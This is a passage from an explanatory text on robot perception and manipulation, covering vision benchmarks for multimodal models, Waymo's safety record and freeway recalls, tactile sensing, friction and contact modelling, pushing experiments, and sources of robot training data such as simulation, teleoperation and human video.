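General-purpose language models now accept pictures, and their mistakes show which parts of seeing remain difficult. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 of these models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, about 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Of all wrong answers, 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path, 23% involved miscounting, and 16% involved something partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, such as keys bunched on a ring.

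Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, so perception would account for a large share of the errors even if it were no harder than the rest. The 73% figure comes from another language model that classified the errors, though a second one put the share at 72%. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the test does not measure how often models misread ordinary pictures.

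Thinking for longer barely helps models with vision, which is a better sign that vision is a separate weakness. Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each question and measured how likely a model was to get all four right on four tries each. When they cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. If a model has misread the picture, further reasoning probably just builds on the mistake.

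People and models also found different questions difficult. People were most accurate on the vision questions (84%) and least accurate on the mathematical ones (76%), while the models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics. Moravec described this pattern, and it is still visible in 2026. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so we can compare how each group ranked across subjects but not the percentages themselves. Overall, individual people answered 90.8% of the questions in the final test correctly, which is less than the best models managed on a single try.

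About half of the models' shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it got right on only some attempts. Asking again can help only with the second kind of mistake, just as taking more pictures can make up for a noisy camera but not a crooked one.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 support the same conclusion. *StateSight* (2026) asks models to reconstruct spatial arrangements from pictures. The most common type of error was misreading the picture, ahead of choosing a wrong line of reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 21 kinds of visual task, including tracking and telling similar things apart, and excludes questions that require specialist knowledge. Like *Humanity's First Exam*, it selects questions partly because they are difficult for current models.

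All three give the model fixed pictures, whereas a robot can move its head and look from the other side. But a robot also has less room for error, because it has to judge positions continually and a mistake can break something.

### Waymo: evidence from the road

Driverless taxis test machine perception on a much larger scale than any benchmark. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected pulses of laser light and so avoids the stereo error. They had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's published crash data. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Nine of their crashes injured a cyclist and seven injured a pedestrian, compared with 65 and 93 at the human rate.

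The human estimate is adjusted upward because drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The comparison for serious injuries is not adjusted this way and shows a 95% reduction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes. The estimate has therefore held up as the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

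These figures measure driving as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about seeing. The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or speeding, and a computer would have an advantage over them even with mediocre vision. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also cautioned in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software, so versions that no longer exist drove many of the miles, and that remote staff can step in when a car has trouble. Still, cars that often failed to notice pedestrians could hardly have produced these numbers.

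The comparison covers only ordinary streets. On freeways, Waymo's cars have had persistent trouble with roadworks. On May 18, 2026, seven of them drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company stopped its freeway rides, changed the software and gradually resumed them from late July. But Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

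California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city it serves. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that the company also issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for failures to obey people directing traffic by hand. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo had corrected the fault with hand signals before it filed the recall, but at the end of November its only remedy for closed lanes was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo says none of the incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have appeared in the crash statistics even if those had included freeways.

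It is not clear how much of this was a failure to see. In the recall notice about the May incidents, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the company says the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A separate recall concerned how the car responded to flooded roads after detecting them. It could detect a flooded lane and slow down but fail to stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator.

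Waymo's record shows that machine perception can be good enough for a demanding job in public, at least with expensive sensors and on familiar kinds of road. It is weaker evidence about robot arms, because an arm has to touch objects in the right place, while a car stays far enough from everything around it that an error of a few centimetres rarely matters.

### What fingertips sense

Touch supplies the information a camera loses when the fingers cover the object. Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo estimated in 1979 that the hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 nerve fibres sensitive to touch. These fibres end in four kinds of receptor, each responding to a different kind of stimulus.

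| Receptor | Responds mainly to | When lifting a knight |
|---|---|---|
| Merkel | Steady pressure, edges | The rim of the base against a finger |
| Meissner | Slow vibration, small movements of the skin | The knight starting to slip |
| Pacinian | Fast vibration, best at about 200–300 cycles a second | The base tapping the board |
| Ruffini | Stretching of the skin | The weight pulling downwards |

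In experiments published in 1984, Johansson and Göran Westling had people lift small objects covered in sandpaper, suede or silk. People gripped the slippery ones harder, using only a little more force than needed to prevent a slip, and they began adjusting about a tenth of a second after contact. When their fingertips were numbed, people no longer adjusted their grip to the surface, even though they could still see the objects.

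### How robots measure touch

The simplest touch sensors measure force. One at the wrist measures the total push and twist on the hand, so it can detect that the gripper has hit something but not where on the fingers. Other sensors cover a finger with a grid of small pads whose electrical resistance or capacitance changes under pressure. More pads give finer detail, but each needs a connection through a part of the robot that bends constantly. Magnetic skins avoid most of this wiring by embedding magnetic particles in soft rubber. Pressing on the rubber moves the particles, and a few chips underneath measure the change in the magnetic field.

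Camera-based sensors give much finer detail. In GelSight, which Micah Johnson and Edward Adelson of MIT introduced in 2009, a small camera inside the fingertip looks at the back of a soft, clear pad with a reflective coating on its outer side. An object pressing on the pad dents the coating. Red, green and blue lamps light the coating from different directions, so each slope in the dent reflects a different mix of colours. A computer can work out the slopes from the colours and use them to map the surface. Dots printed on the pad show how far the object is dragging it sideways, which gives warning of a slip.

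This works so well because the designers have removed most of what makes ordinary vision ambiguous. Each of the three lamps has a known strength and direction, and gives a brightness equation like the one for the matt surface above. The only three unknowns are the reflectance of the coating and the two numbers that describe the slope, so there are as many equations as unknowns. The coating also hides the object's colour, shine and transparency, and a drinking glass leaves the same sort of dent as a wooden cup of the same shape.

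Meta's Digit 360, an artificial fingertip announced in 2024, can resolve details of about 7 micrometres and forces of a thousandth of a newton, roughly the weight of a tenth of a gram. By these measures it is more sensitive than a human finger. But camera-based sensors are generally bulky, and their gel wears out. A camera taking 60 pictures a second also cannot follow vibrations faster than 30 cycles a second, far below the range in which Pacinian receptors work best, so Digit 360 adds other sensors, including ones for vibration. People also feel with their palms and the sides of their fingers, and covering a whole hand with sensors is harder than building one good fingertip.

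### Why touch has no ImageNet

The bigger obstacle to learning is the shortage of touch data. ImageNet's creators could collect millions of pictures because people had already put them online. People don't generally post recordings of what their fingers feel, and few own a device that could make them. Somebody has to press a sensor against each object, and the sensor covers only a square centimetre or two at a time.

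In 2024, Meta researchers trained Sparsh, a general model of touch, on about 460,000 images from camera-based touch sensors, a large collection for the field. OpenAI's CLIP, a vision model from 2021, had trained on 400 million captioned pictures, almost 900 times as many. Those pictures already had captions when they were collected, whereas recordings of touch have no labels unless the experimenters add them.

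Recordings of touch are also harder to reuse. A cup looks much the same in photographs from different phones, but touch sensors differ in the softness of the gel, the position of the lamps and even the quantity they measure, so a network trained on one sensor may do badly on another. Replacing a worn pad can also change the readings. Pressing harder or sliding the finger sideways over the same cup produces a different recording, so touch data has to cover many ways of touching each object. Some manipulation policies use touch, but many robots still learn to handle objects from camera images and joint angles alone.

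## Why is it hard to predict what happens when a robot touches something?

Even a robot that knew exactly where a cup stood could not be sure what would happen when its fingers closed on the cup. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) describes how contact stops surfaces from passing through each other and uses up energy when they slide. Friction comes from microscopic bumps that stick, bend and interlock. Simulating each bump would take far too much computation for anything the size of a robot, so engineers use simple laws that reproduce the overall effect.

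### How hard to squeeze a cup

Coulomb's law says that the friction force *F* between two surfaces has a limit:

*F* ≤ μ*N*,

where *N* is the force pressing the surfaces together and μ, the coefficient of friction, depends on the materials. Below the limit the surfaces *stick*, and friction takes whatever value keeps them still. If that would require more than μ*N*, they *slip*, and friction stays at μ*N* while opposing the motion.

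Suppose two fingers hold a 0.3 kg cup from opposite sides, each pressing with force *N*. The cup weighs *mg* = 0.3 × 9.8 = 2.9 newtons, and the fingers together can supply at most 2μ*N* of friction, where μ is the coefficient of friction, so the cup stays up if 2μ*N* ≥ *mg*. With μ = 0.5, each finger must press with about 2.9 newtons. If the surface is wet and μ drops to 0.2, each must press with about 7.4 newtons.

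A robot that squeezed with 5 N would therefore hold the dry cup but drop the wet one, which would fall about 1.6 cm in the first tenth of a second. At that force, the cup slips if μ is below about 0.29, and the robot usually doesn't know μ. Squeezing hard every time would work for a steel mug but crush a paper cup. The robot may not know the weight either, and 200 ml of water in the cup would raise the required force by two thirds.

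Friction also limits the direction in which a finger can push. The total force at a contact can tilt away from the perpendicular to the surface by at most the angle whose tangent is μ, which is 27° for μ = 0.5 and 11° for μ = 0.2. The permitted directions form a *friction cone*. Two fingertips can squeeze a cup firmly only if the line between them lies inside both cones. On a straight-sided cup 70 mm across, one fingertip can be up to 35 mm higher than the other if the surface is dry (μ = 0.5), but only 14 mm if it is wet (μ = 0.2). If the height difference is larger, squeezing harder makes the cup turn or slip.

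### Abrupt switches between equations

Two conditions summarise contact:

gap × *N* = 0 and (μ*N* − *F*) × slipping speed = 0,

where none of the quantities can be negative. Under the first, surfaces that are apart exert no force on each other. Under the second, surfaces can slip only when friction has reached its limit. Each condition is simple, but each makes the motion switch from one set of equations to another. As a finger approaches a cup, the cup does not move at all. At contact, its speed can jump within milliseconds.

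At each point where a robot could touch an object, the two surfaces can be apart, sticking or slipping, so *n* points have up to 3ⁿ combinations, or 59,049 for ten points. The number can reach trillions for a hand turning an object between its fingers, according to *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (Pang, Suh and colleagues, 2022). Planners that search the combinations one at a time can therefore handle only a few switches from one combination to another.

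Even predicting a single instant is difficult, because the force at one contact affects which others slip. If the computer knew which contacts slipped, in what direction, and how much friction each could supply, the rest would be a standard problem it could solve reliably. But Beker and colleagues report that no known algorithm solves the full problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size. Most simulators therefore drop a term from the equations to make them easier to solve, but as a result a sliding object may lift slightly off the table, and one that should stay still may creep. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) found in *Contact Models in Robotics* that some common approximations severely widen the reality gap, the difference between simulation and the physical world.

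### Why small improvements are hard to find

Many planning and learning methods rely on *gradients*, which measure how much a small change in an action would improve the result. Suppose a robot scores 1 for lifting the dry cup and 0 for dropping it. The score jumps from 0 to 1 at a grip of 2.9 N. At 2.5 N the gradient is zero, because squeezing slightly harder still fails, so the robot can't use the gradient to learn that it should squeeze harder.

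Random variation in grip force makes it easier to find the right force. If the robot's actual grip varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.5 N, it succeeds about 19% of the time when it aims for 2.5 N and about 25% when it aims for 2.6 N. The average score rises smoothly, which gives the robot a direction in which to adjust its target. Pang and colleagues argue that this is part of the reason reinforcement learning, which tries many randomly varied actions, has worked on tasks where planners failed.

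However, the robot has to average the scores rather than the gradients, because the gradient of each attempt is still zero, and so is their average. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) proved in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that gradients computed inside a simulator can be wrong in this way wherever the outcome jumps. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp doesn't necessarily help. Suppose only one attempt in a hundred lands on the ramp. A batch of 50 attempts then misses it about 60% of the time, and the robot again gets a gradient of zero.

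A gentler ramp gives better gradients but less realistic contact. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) similarly reports that gradients become very noisy as designers stiffen simulated contact to make it realistic. It is less clear how much the jumps matter in practice. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), Onoda, Parmas and colleagues got strong results on simulated robot tasks with a method that reduces the noise without trying to detect jumps.

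Planning can also work for tasks that involve contact. Pang and colleagues smoothed the contact equations directly, so that a simulated finger exerts a slight force on an object before touching it, and combined them with a planner that explores many possible routes to the goal. The planner took about a minute to find plans for tasks such as turning an object in a hand and opening a door, with results comparable to reinforcement learning and far less computation. Their model ignores momentum, so it suits slow motions dominated by friction but not throwing or catching.

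### The same push, 2,000 times

These methods all assume that the friction law is right. In *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*, Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016) tested how well the law predicts one of the simplest things a robot can do, pushing a flat object across a table. An industrial arm used a steel rod to push 11 steel shapes on plywood, rubbery polyurethane and two hard plastics, ABS and Delrin. It made about 6,000 pushes for each combination of shape and surface. The arm positioned the rod to within 0.1 mm, and cameras tracked the object to within half a millimetre and half a degree.

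Yu and colleagues found that the coefficient of friction, μ, was not constant. It fell by 22% on Delrin after the block had slid along the same track 100 times. On polyurethane it rose to about 1 at high speed, although speed should make no difference under Coulomb's law, and friction was about one and a half times as strong in some directions as in others.

They then repeated one push 2,000 times on each surface. The rod pushed a square block, 9 cm wide and weighing 837 g, for 15 cm at 2 cm per second, starting halfway between the middle of one side and the corner. The standard deviation of the block's final position was 3.4 mm on Delrin and 11.7 mm on polyurethane, and the standard deviation of its rotation ranged from 1.3° to 4.5°. On ABS, the final positions formed at least three clusters, so the average position was not necessarily a likely one.

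A standard simulator gave a single prediction for all four surfaces. It missed the average final position by about 6 mm on plywood and 47 mm on Delrin, the surface with the most repeatable results. So the usual model of a process can be badly wrong even when the process is quite repeatable.

Two years later, *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* (Ma and Rodriguez, 2018) showed that much of this scatter came from the direction the block faced on the board, not from chance. Each push was the same relative to the block, but between pushes the arm dragged the block back to the middle of the board and left it facing a different way. Because friction depends on direction, the next push had a different result. Ma and Rodriguez fitted a curve that predicts the result from the block's starting orientation on the board. The table compares the original spread with the error that remained after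 the curve's prediction. Positions are measured along the axis on which they varied most.

| Surface | Position: spread | Position: remaining error | Rotation: spread | Rotation: remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 5.3 mm | 3.2 mm | 3.2° | 3.0° |
| Delrin | 3.2 mm | 1.6 mm | 1.3° | 1.3° |
| Plywood | 8.6 mm | 3.4 mm | 4.7° | 2.1° |
| Polyurethane | 11.4 mm | 1.6 mm | 4.5° | 1.1° |

The orientation explained nearly all the variation on polyurethane, which had looked the least predictable, but little of the variation in rotation on the two hard plastics. Ma and Rodriguez attribute the remaining variation on those plastics mainly to wear.

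A deterministic model gives one answer for each set of inputs. If those inputs describe only the push relative to the block, the model's typical error cannot be smaller than the spread in outcomes, however good its physics. Adding the orientation helps, but a robot in a kitchen would need a similar curve for every object on every surface, and would have to update each one as the surfaces wore down. Ma and Rodriguez call the variability "explainable but inevitable in practice".

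If you push a pencil across a table with one finger, it soon swings to one side. In *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, the Berkeley roboticist says that no model could ever predict exactly how, because the motion depends on tiny points of contact underneath the pencil that nobody can see. The polyurethane results suggest that a better model could explain more than he thinks, but he is right that a robot cannot inspect the underside of an object while pushing it.

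A robot can at least learn how uncertain the result of each push is. In *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, Bauza and Rodriguez (2017) pushed a block from many points and angles, repeating each short push 100 times. For some pushes the block's paths converged, for others they spread out, and for a few they split into separate groups. The random variation was typically 10–40% of the expected movement. After about 100 examples, a model that learned both the average result and the variation predicted the average better than the standard formula. It stopped improving before 1,000 examples, or about five minutes of pushing. The model applied to only one object on one surface.

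### Cloth and liquids

A towel can fold anywhere, so describing its shape takes far more than the six numbers that locate a rigid block. A grid of points one centimetre apart on a towel 30 cm square has 31 × 31 = 961 points. Recording three coordinates for each takes 2,883 numbers, and would still miss a fine crease. A crumpled towel also touches itself in many places, most of them hidden, and each can stick or slip.

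A liquid has no fixed set of points to follow, because it can split into drops and merge again. When a robot tilts a half-full cup, the water moves to one side and changes the force the fingers need to hold the cup. If the robot stops suddenly, the water keeps moving.

Success can also be hard to define. Mason's (2018) review of the field, *Toward Robotic Manipulation*, gives the example of tying shoelaces, where the goal is not one exact position of the laces. Because many arrangements will do, this can make the task easier as well as harder. A robot folding a towel may need to find only two corners, and can ignore most of the 2,883 numbers.

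### How errors add up

Most useful tasks involve a series of contacts, so the risk of failure compounds, as it did over the chess arm's 40 moves. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 60% of the time. If it notices 80% of its failures and can retry each of those steps once, its chance of completing a step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8%, and its chance of completing all ten rises to about 89%. If it noticed every failure, its chance of completing all ten would be about 98%. Learning to detect and correct mistakes can therefore help as much as a large improvement in basic skill.

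These figures assume that the robot can try again after every failure and that one step doesn't affect the next. A robot can pick up a dropped block and try again, but it can't do the same with a broken egg. Small errors can also build up across steps even when no step fails. If each of ten pushes adds an independent error of 5 mm, the typical total is 5 × √10, or about 16 mm. If every push errs by 5 mm in the same direction, the total is 50 mm.

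How much this matters depends on the job. Goldberg points out that a warehouse can tolerate dropping around 1% of its packages, but a surgeon cannot risk puncturing an organ.

### Managing without exact predictions

In his review, Mason calls "manipulation is hard" the main lesson of robotics, and friction is only part of his explanation. Hands need to be strong, precise, compact, soft and sensitive all at once. An object's exact shape, material and weight distribution are rarely known in advance, and the number of possible plans is enormous. Some uncertainty always remains, and even a little can make some tasks fail.

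Mason illustrates the last point with two examples from Goertz, an early builder of remotely operated arms. To turn a crank, the hand only has to move in a circle, but if the robot's circle differs slightly from the crank's, the hand and crank push against each other and the forces can become large. To put a peg in a hole, the robot may need more precision than either its camera or its arm can provide.

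A robot can write on a blackboard or put a peg in a hole without predicting the contact exactly if it can give way when it meets resistance, which engineers call *compliance*. Suppose the blackboard is 2 mm closer than the robot expects. If the arm resists with 50 N for each millimetre of displacement, it presses with 100 N and the chalk breaks. If it resists with only 0.5 N per millimetre, it presses with 1 N. Better still, the robot can control its position along the board and its force towards the board. Springs can provide some compliance without any computation. For example, the remote center compliance is a springy wrist that lets a peg shift and tilt as the edge of the hole pushes against it, so contact guides the peg in.

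Some motions reduce uncertainty by themselves. If the gripper that arrives 15 mm to one side of the chess knight opens its fingers to 80 mm instead of 40 mm, they fit around the knight. As they close, the first finger to touch the knight pushes it towards the middle, so many different starting positions lead to the same final one. Factories use the same principle to line up parts, for example by squeezing them several times or tilting them in a tray. Goldberg describes people doing something similar when they curl their fingers around an object to trap it before they grip it.

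Feedback lets a robot correct much of the remaining error. The rod in Yu and colleagues' experiment followed a fixed path whatever the block did, so the scatter overstates the error of a robot that watches the block and adjusts its push. A robot that senses the wet cup starting to slip can tighten its grip without knowing μ, as long as it reacts before the cup has fallen far.

People can't predict the path of Goldberg's pencil either, yet they pick up pencils all the time, so exact prediction can't be what sets them apart from robots. The methods that let robots manage without it each have limits. Mason notes that friction can wedge a block crookedly between the gripper's fingers when it should have lined up with them. The springy wrist is good at inserting pegs but wouldn't help with a towel. Soft fingers mould themselves around many objects but struggle to put a coin in a slot, according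 to a 2018 article by Columbia Engineering. In the same article, the Columbia roboticist Matei Ciocarlie says that building a hand for a specific object and situation is not a problem, and that "it's versatility that's the difficulty".

Better hands alone may not provide that versatility. Dmitry Berenson of the University of Michigan notes in the article that people with simple prosthetic hooks can tie their shoes and make sandwiches. They know which motions will work with a hook, and can change the plan when one doesn't. Engineers can work out such motions in advance for a factory part that always arrives in the same position. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* argues that robots will have to learn how to handle everything else, because the world varies too much for anyone to give them accurate models of every object and skill beforehand.

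## How much practice does a robot need, and where can it come from?

The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero learned from about five million games, which its computers played in three days. A robot arm making one grasp every ten seconds would take about 19 months, without a pause, to make five million grasps. A billion one-second actions would take about 32 years.

Real practice is slower than this, because somebody has to put the objects back, free the arm when it jams and repair it. An untrained policy also tries actions that damage the robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI maintained a robot hand moved by tendons. The team redesigned a pulley so that the wrist tendon lasted more than three times as long, and upgraded the tensioners so that the finger tendons lasted five to ten times as long.

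Researchers have tried to get around these limits by running many robots at once, training robots in simulators, recording people as they control robots, and training robots on video of people using their own hands.

### Many arms at once

In 2016, Google researchers filled a room with robot arms and left them to pick objects out of bins. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes the network they trained. Given a camera picture and a proposed movement of the gripper, the network estimated the probability that the gripper would pick something up if it moved there and closed. The system scored a few hundred proposed movements at a time, started the arm on the best one, and repeated this two to five times a second.

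The arms scored their own attempts. If the fingers had not closed fully, they were probably holding something. This test could miss thin objects, so the arm also photographed the bin before and after opening its gripper. Any difference between the photos meant that it had dropped something, which was then back in the bin for another attempt. People only had to switch on the system and change the objects now and then.

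Levine and colleagues used between six and 14 robot arms to make about 800,000 attempts to grasp objects in two months. At first, the arms moved at random and succeeded 10–30% of the time. The researchers later retrained their neural network on parts of the data and had each version empty a bin of unfamiliar objects.

| Share of the attempts | Pictures used | Failures in the first 30 grasps |
|---|---|---|
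| 12% | 0.18 million | 47.5% |
| 25% | 0.41 million | 36.7% |
| 50% | 0.90 million | 25.0% |
| 100% | 2.90 million | 17.5% |

Each doubling removed roughly a quarter to a third of the failures. The later attempts also had more pictures each and succeeded more often, so the table overstates the effect of quantity alone. Even if the trend continued, reaching a failure rate of 1% would take about eight more doublings. That is 200 million grasps, or some 40 years at the same pace.

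A better learning method turned out to be much cheaper. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, used reinforcement learning to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the eventual reward from taking action *a* when the camera and gripper readings are *s*. Training moves each estimate towards

*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is what the robot observes next, the maximum is over its next actions *a*′, and γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. A push that picks up nothing can therefore have a high value if it makes a good grasp possible. In one case, the arm knocked over a ketchup bottle that was easier to pick up lying down. The method can also learn from old attempts by earlier policies, so the team could keep reusing its data.

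QT-Opt trained a policy on 580,000 grasp attempts by seven robot arms, and the policy picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. After another 28,000 attempts by the latest policy, the success rate was 96%. The 2016 method, trained on 900,000 attempts, succeeded 78% of the time on the same test. The last 28,000 attempts made up less than 5% of QT-Opt's data but removed more than two thirds of the remaining failures, probably because the network could learn from its current mistakes. QT-Opt's advantage over the 2016 method was smaller when an arm had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects. QT-Opt succeeded on 76% of the attempts and the 2016 method on 72%, since the last few objects were usually small and often stuck in a corner.

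QT-Opt's data came to about 800 hours of robot time. Seven arms running day and night could have recorded that much in five days, but collecting it took four months, spread over several experiments. During working hours, people changed the objects every four hours.

Picking objects out of a bin is also unusually convenient to practise, because the robot can judge the result and reset the task by itself. A robot practising folding would have to recognise a good fold and then crumple the towel again before the next attempt. Levine and colleagues expected their policy to do badly on robots that differed much from their own. They also expected it to do badly on shelves, because every training attempt was on a flat surface.

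### Simulators and the reality gap

Simulated arms don't wear out, and resetting them takes no time. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), a policy gathered about 100 million steps of simulated practice in eight hours on 100 processor cores. At about 0.04 seconds a step, a real arm would have needed 46 days of continuous movement to take as many steps.

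The difficulty is the *reality gap*, the mismatch between simulation and the physical world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well the same policy performs in the two settings. Simplified models of contact are a major cause of the reality gap, but there are many others. Most simulators assume that a motor responds instantly and in exact proportion to the command, whereas real motors lag, have slack in their gears and weaken as the battery runs down. Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare, and simulated messages never arrive late. Training tends to make these errors matter more, because a policy can earn reward by exploiting them.

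Nobody can remove the reality gap entirely, but a policy can work despite it. *Domain randomisation* means varying the simulator during training so that reality looks like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied it to vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to locate simple shapes on a table. For every picture, they changed the lights, the camera position, the stray objects, and the colours and patterns of everything in the scene, using deliberately crude patterns such as random checks. The network trained on no real pictures of the task, yet it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. This was still a sizeable gap from its error of 0.3–0.5 cm in simulation, but the estimates were good enough for a robot to pick objects out of clutter.

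Peng and colleagues randomised the physics instead. Their task was to push a puck across a table to a target with a seven-jointed arm, and the procedure went as follows:

1. Choose the uncertain quantities and a range for each. There were 95, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times the default), the puck's friction and the delay between actions.
2. At the start of each simulated attempt, draw a random value for every quantity.
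3. Let the policy attempt the task without knowing these values.
4. Adjust the policy to increase its average reward over all the draws.
5. Run it on the real arm without further training.

The policy had a memory, so it could infer from the last few movements how the puck was responding. The team also trained versions without some of the variation and tested them on the real arm.

| Training in simulation | Success on the real arm | Attempts |
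|---|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 89% | 28 |
| Masses of the arm's parts fixed | 64% | 22 |
| Puck friction fixed | 48% | 27 |
| Delay between actions fixed | 29% | 17 |
| No sensor noise | 25% | 12 |
| Nothing randomised, no memory | 0% | 10 |

The zero in the last row is partly due to the missing memory, but a policy without memory still succeeded 67% of the time if its training was randomised. Delays and sensor noise mattered even more than friction, though there were few attempts. The test was also lenient, because the puck only had to end up within 7 cm of the target, about the puck's own radius, and a motion-capture system supplied the puck's position. Still, the policy succeeded 91% of the time with a packet of crisps attached under the puck, even though it had never practised with such physics.

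### Measure the robot or vary the simulator?

*System identification* reduces the gap by measuring the real robot. Engineers send it a series of commands, record how it moves, run the same commands in the simulator, and adjust the simulator's settings until the two motions match. Suppose a real puck moving at 1 m/s slides for 17 cm before it stops. Its coefficient of friction is then

μ = *v*² / (2*gd*) = 1² / (2 × 9.8 × 0.17) = 0.30.

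A policy trained with μ = 0.30 can flick the puck and let it slide to the target. If μ instead varies between 0.2 and 0.4 in training and the policy has no measurement of it, the same flick could send the puck anywhere from 13 to 26 cm, so keeping the gripper against the puck all the way is safer. Randomisation thus tends to produce cautious policies. *Phys2Real* (2025) describes them as settling for averaged behaviour, but also notes that a simulator tuned once by identification does not adapt when conditions change.

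Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measuring the real system with randomising the simulator, using a pendulum that a motor had to swing up. A second simulator, with a hidden mass and length, stood in for the real pendulum. Scores closer to zero were better. A policy trained on a wrong guess at the mass and length scored −771. Five measured runs improved this to about −420 and ten to −344, almost as good as the −337 after fifty. A policy trained without measurements, on values randomised over a wide range that included the true ones, scored only −749.

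This was an easy case for measurement, as Rizvi and Tomar say, because only two numbers were unknown and the simulator used exactly the right equations. If a simulator uses a simplified friction law, no value of μ will make it match a real table. Randomisation is more likely to help with errors of that kind.

Many projects both correct the simulator and randomise its settings. Akkaya and colleagues recorded the real and simulated hands carrying out the same commands, and noticed that the outer two joints of the real fingers did not bend together in the way the simulated ones did. They added a tendon and pulleys to the simulation to correct this, then used *automatic domain randomisation*, which widens the ranges of the randomised settings as the policy improves.

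Robots trained in simulation can also improve substantially with some real practice. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites RCAN, a grasping system from 2019 that converts each camera picture into a plain simulated style before choosing an action. It succeeded on 70% of real grasps without any real practice and 91% after 5,000 real attempts. The first QT-Opt policy achieved a comparable success rate but needed more than a hundred times as many real attempts. RCAN's approach works less well when the simulator gets the physics of touch wrong, because converting the pictures does not correct the simulated forces.

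### People driving robots

Teleoperated demonstrations let a robot skip the early stage in which it mostly fails. They also come from a real robot handling real objects, so there is no reality gap.

Demonstrations take up a person's time as well as a robot's. Google's RT-1 project used 13 robots over 17 months to collect about 130,000 of them, according to He and Xu. That is about 20 per robot per day. If an operator costs $30 an hour and half of each shift produces usable recordings, an hour of data costs $60 in wages, not counting the robot, the building or anyone who checks the results.

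Even so, collections of robot data have grown quickly. Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from different robots, and AgiBot World each contain about a million recordings. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data in 2025. At $60 an hour, 100,000 hours of teleoperation would cost $6 million in wages.

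More recordings do not always help. He and Xu point out that changing how much of the training data comes from each source can change the results considerably, and that a network trained on several collections may learn to recognise which collection a picture came from instead of what to do. At worst, it performs less well than a network trained only on data from the target robot, which researchers call negative transfer.

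### Learning from human hands

People handle objects all day, and a small head-mounted camera can record them without a robot. This *egocentric* video shows the hands and objects from roughly where a robot's head camera would be. But it contains no motor commands, so researchers have to work out from the hand movements what a robot should do.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, assembled 50,000 hours of such video, more than 40,000 of them from the internet. They started with about 104,000 hours and discarded clips in which the hands were out of view, little was happening, or the estimated hand positions jumped about. The position and orientation of each wrist became the target position and orientation of a gripper. The gripper's opening came from the distance *d* between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

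*g* = (*d* − *d*_closed) / (*d*_open − *d*_closed),

limited to values between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). If a closed pinch measures 1 cm and an open one 11 cm, fingertips 6 cm apart give *g* = 0.5, and a gripper that opens to 80 mm would open to 40 mm. Each hand takes three numbers for position, four for orientation and one for opening, or 16 for the pair. The other three fingers disappear in this conversion, and so does any information about how hard the person was squeezing.

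Ma and colleagues first trained a network on the video, a stage known as *pretraining*. They then trained it on 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, all with the same plain background. The most informative tests changed the scene, because a policy can do well in a familiar one by learning its details.

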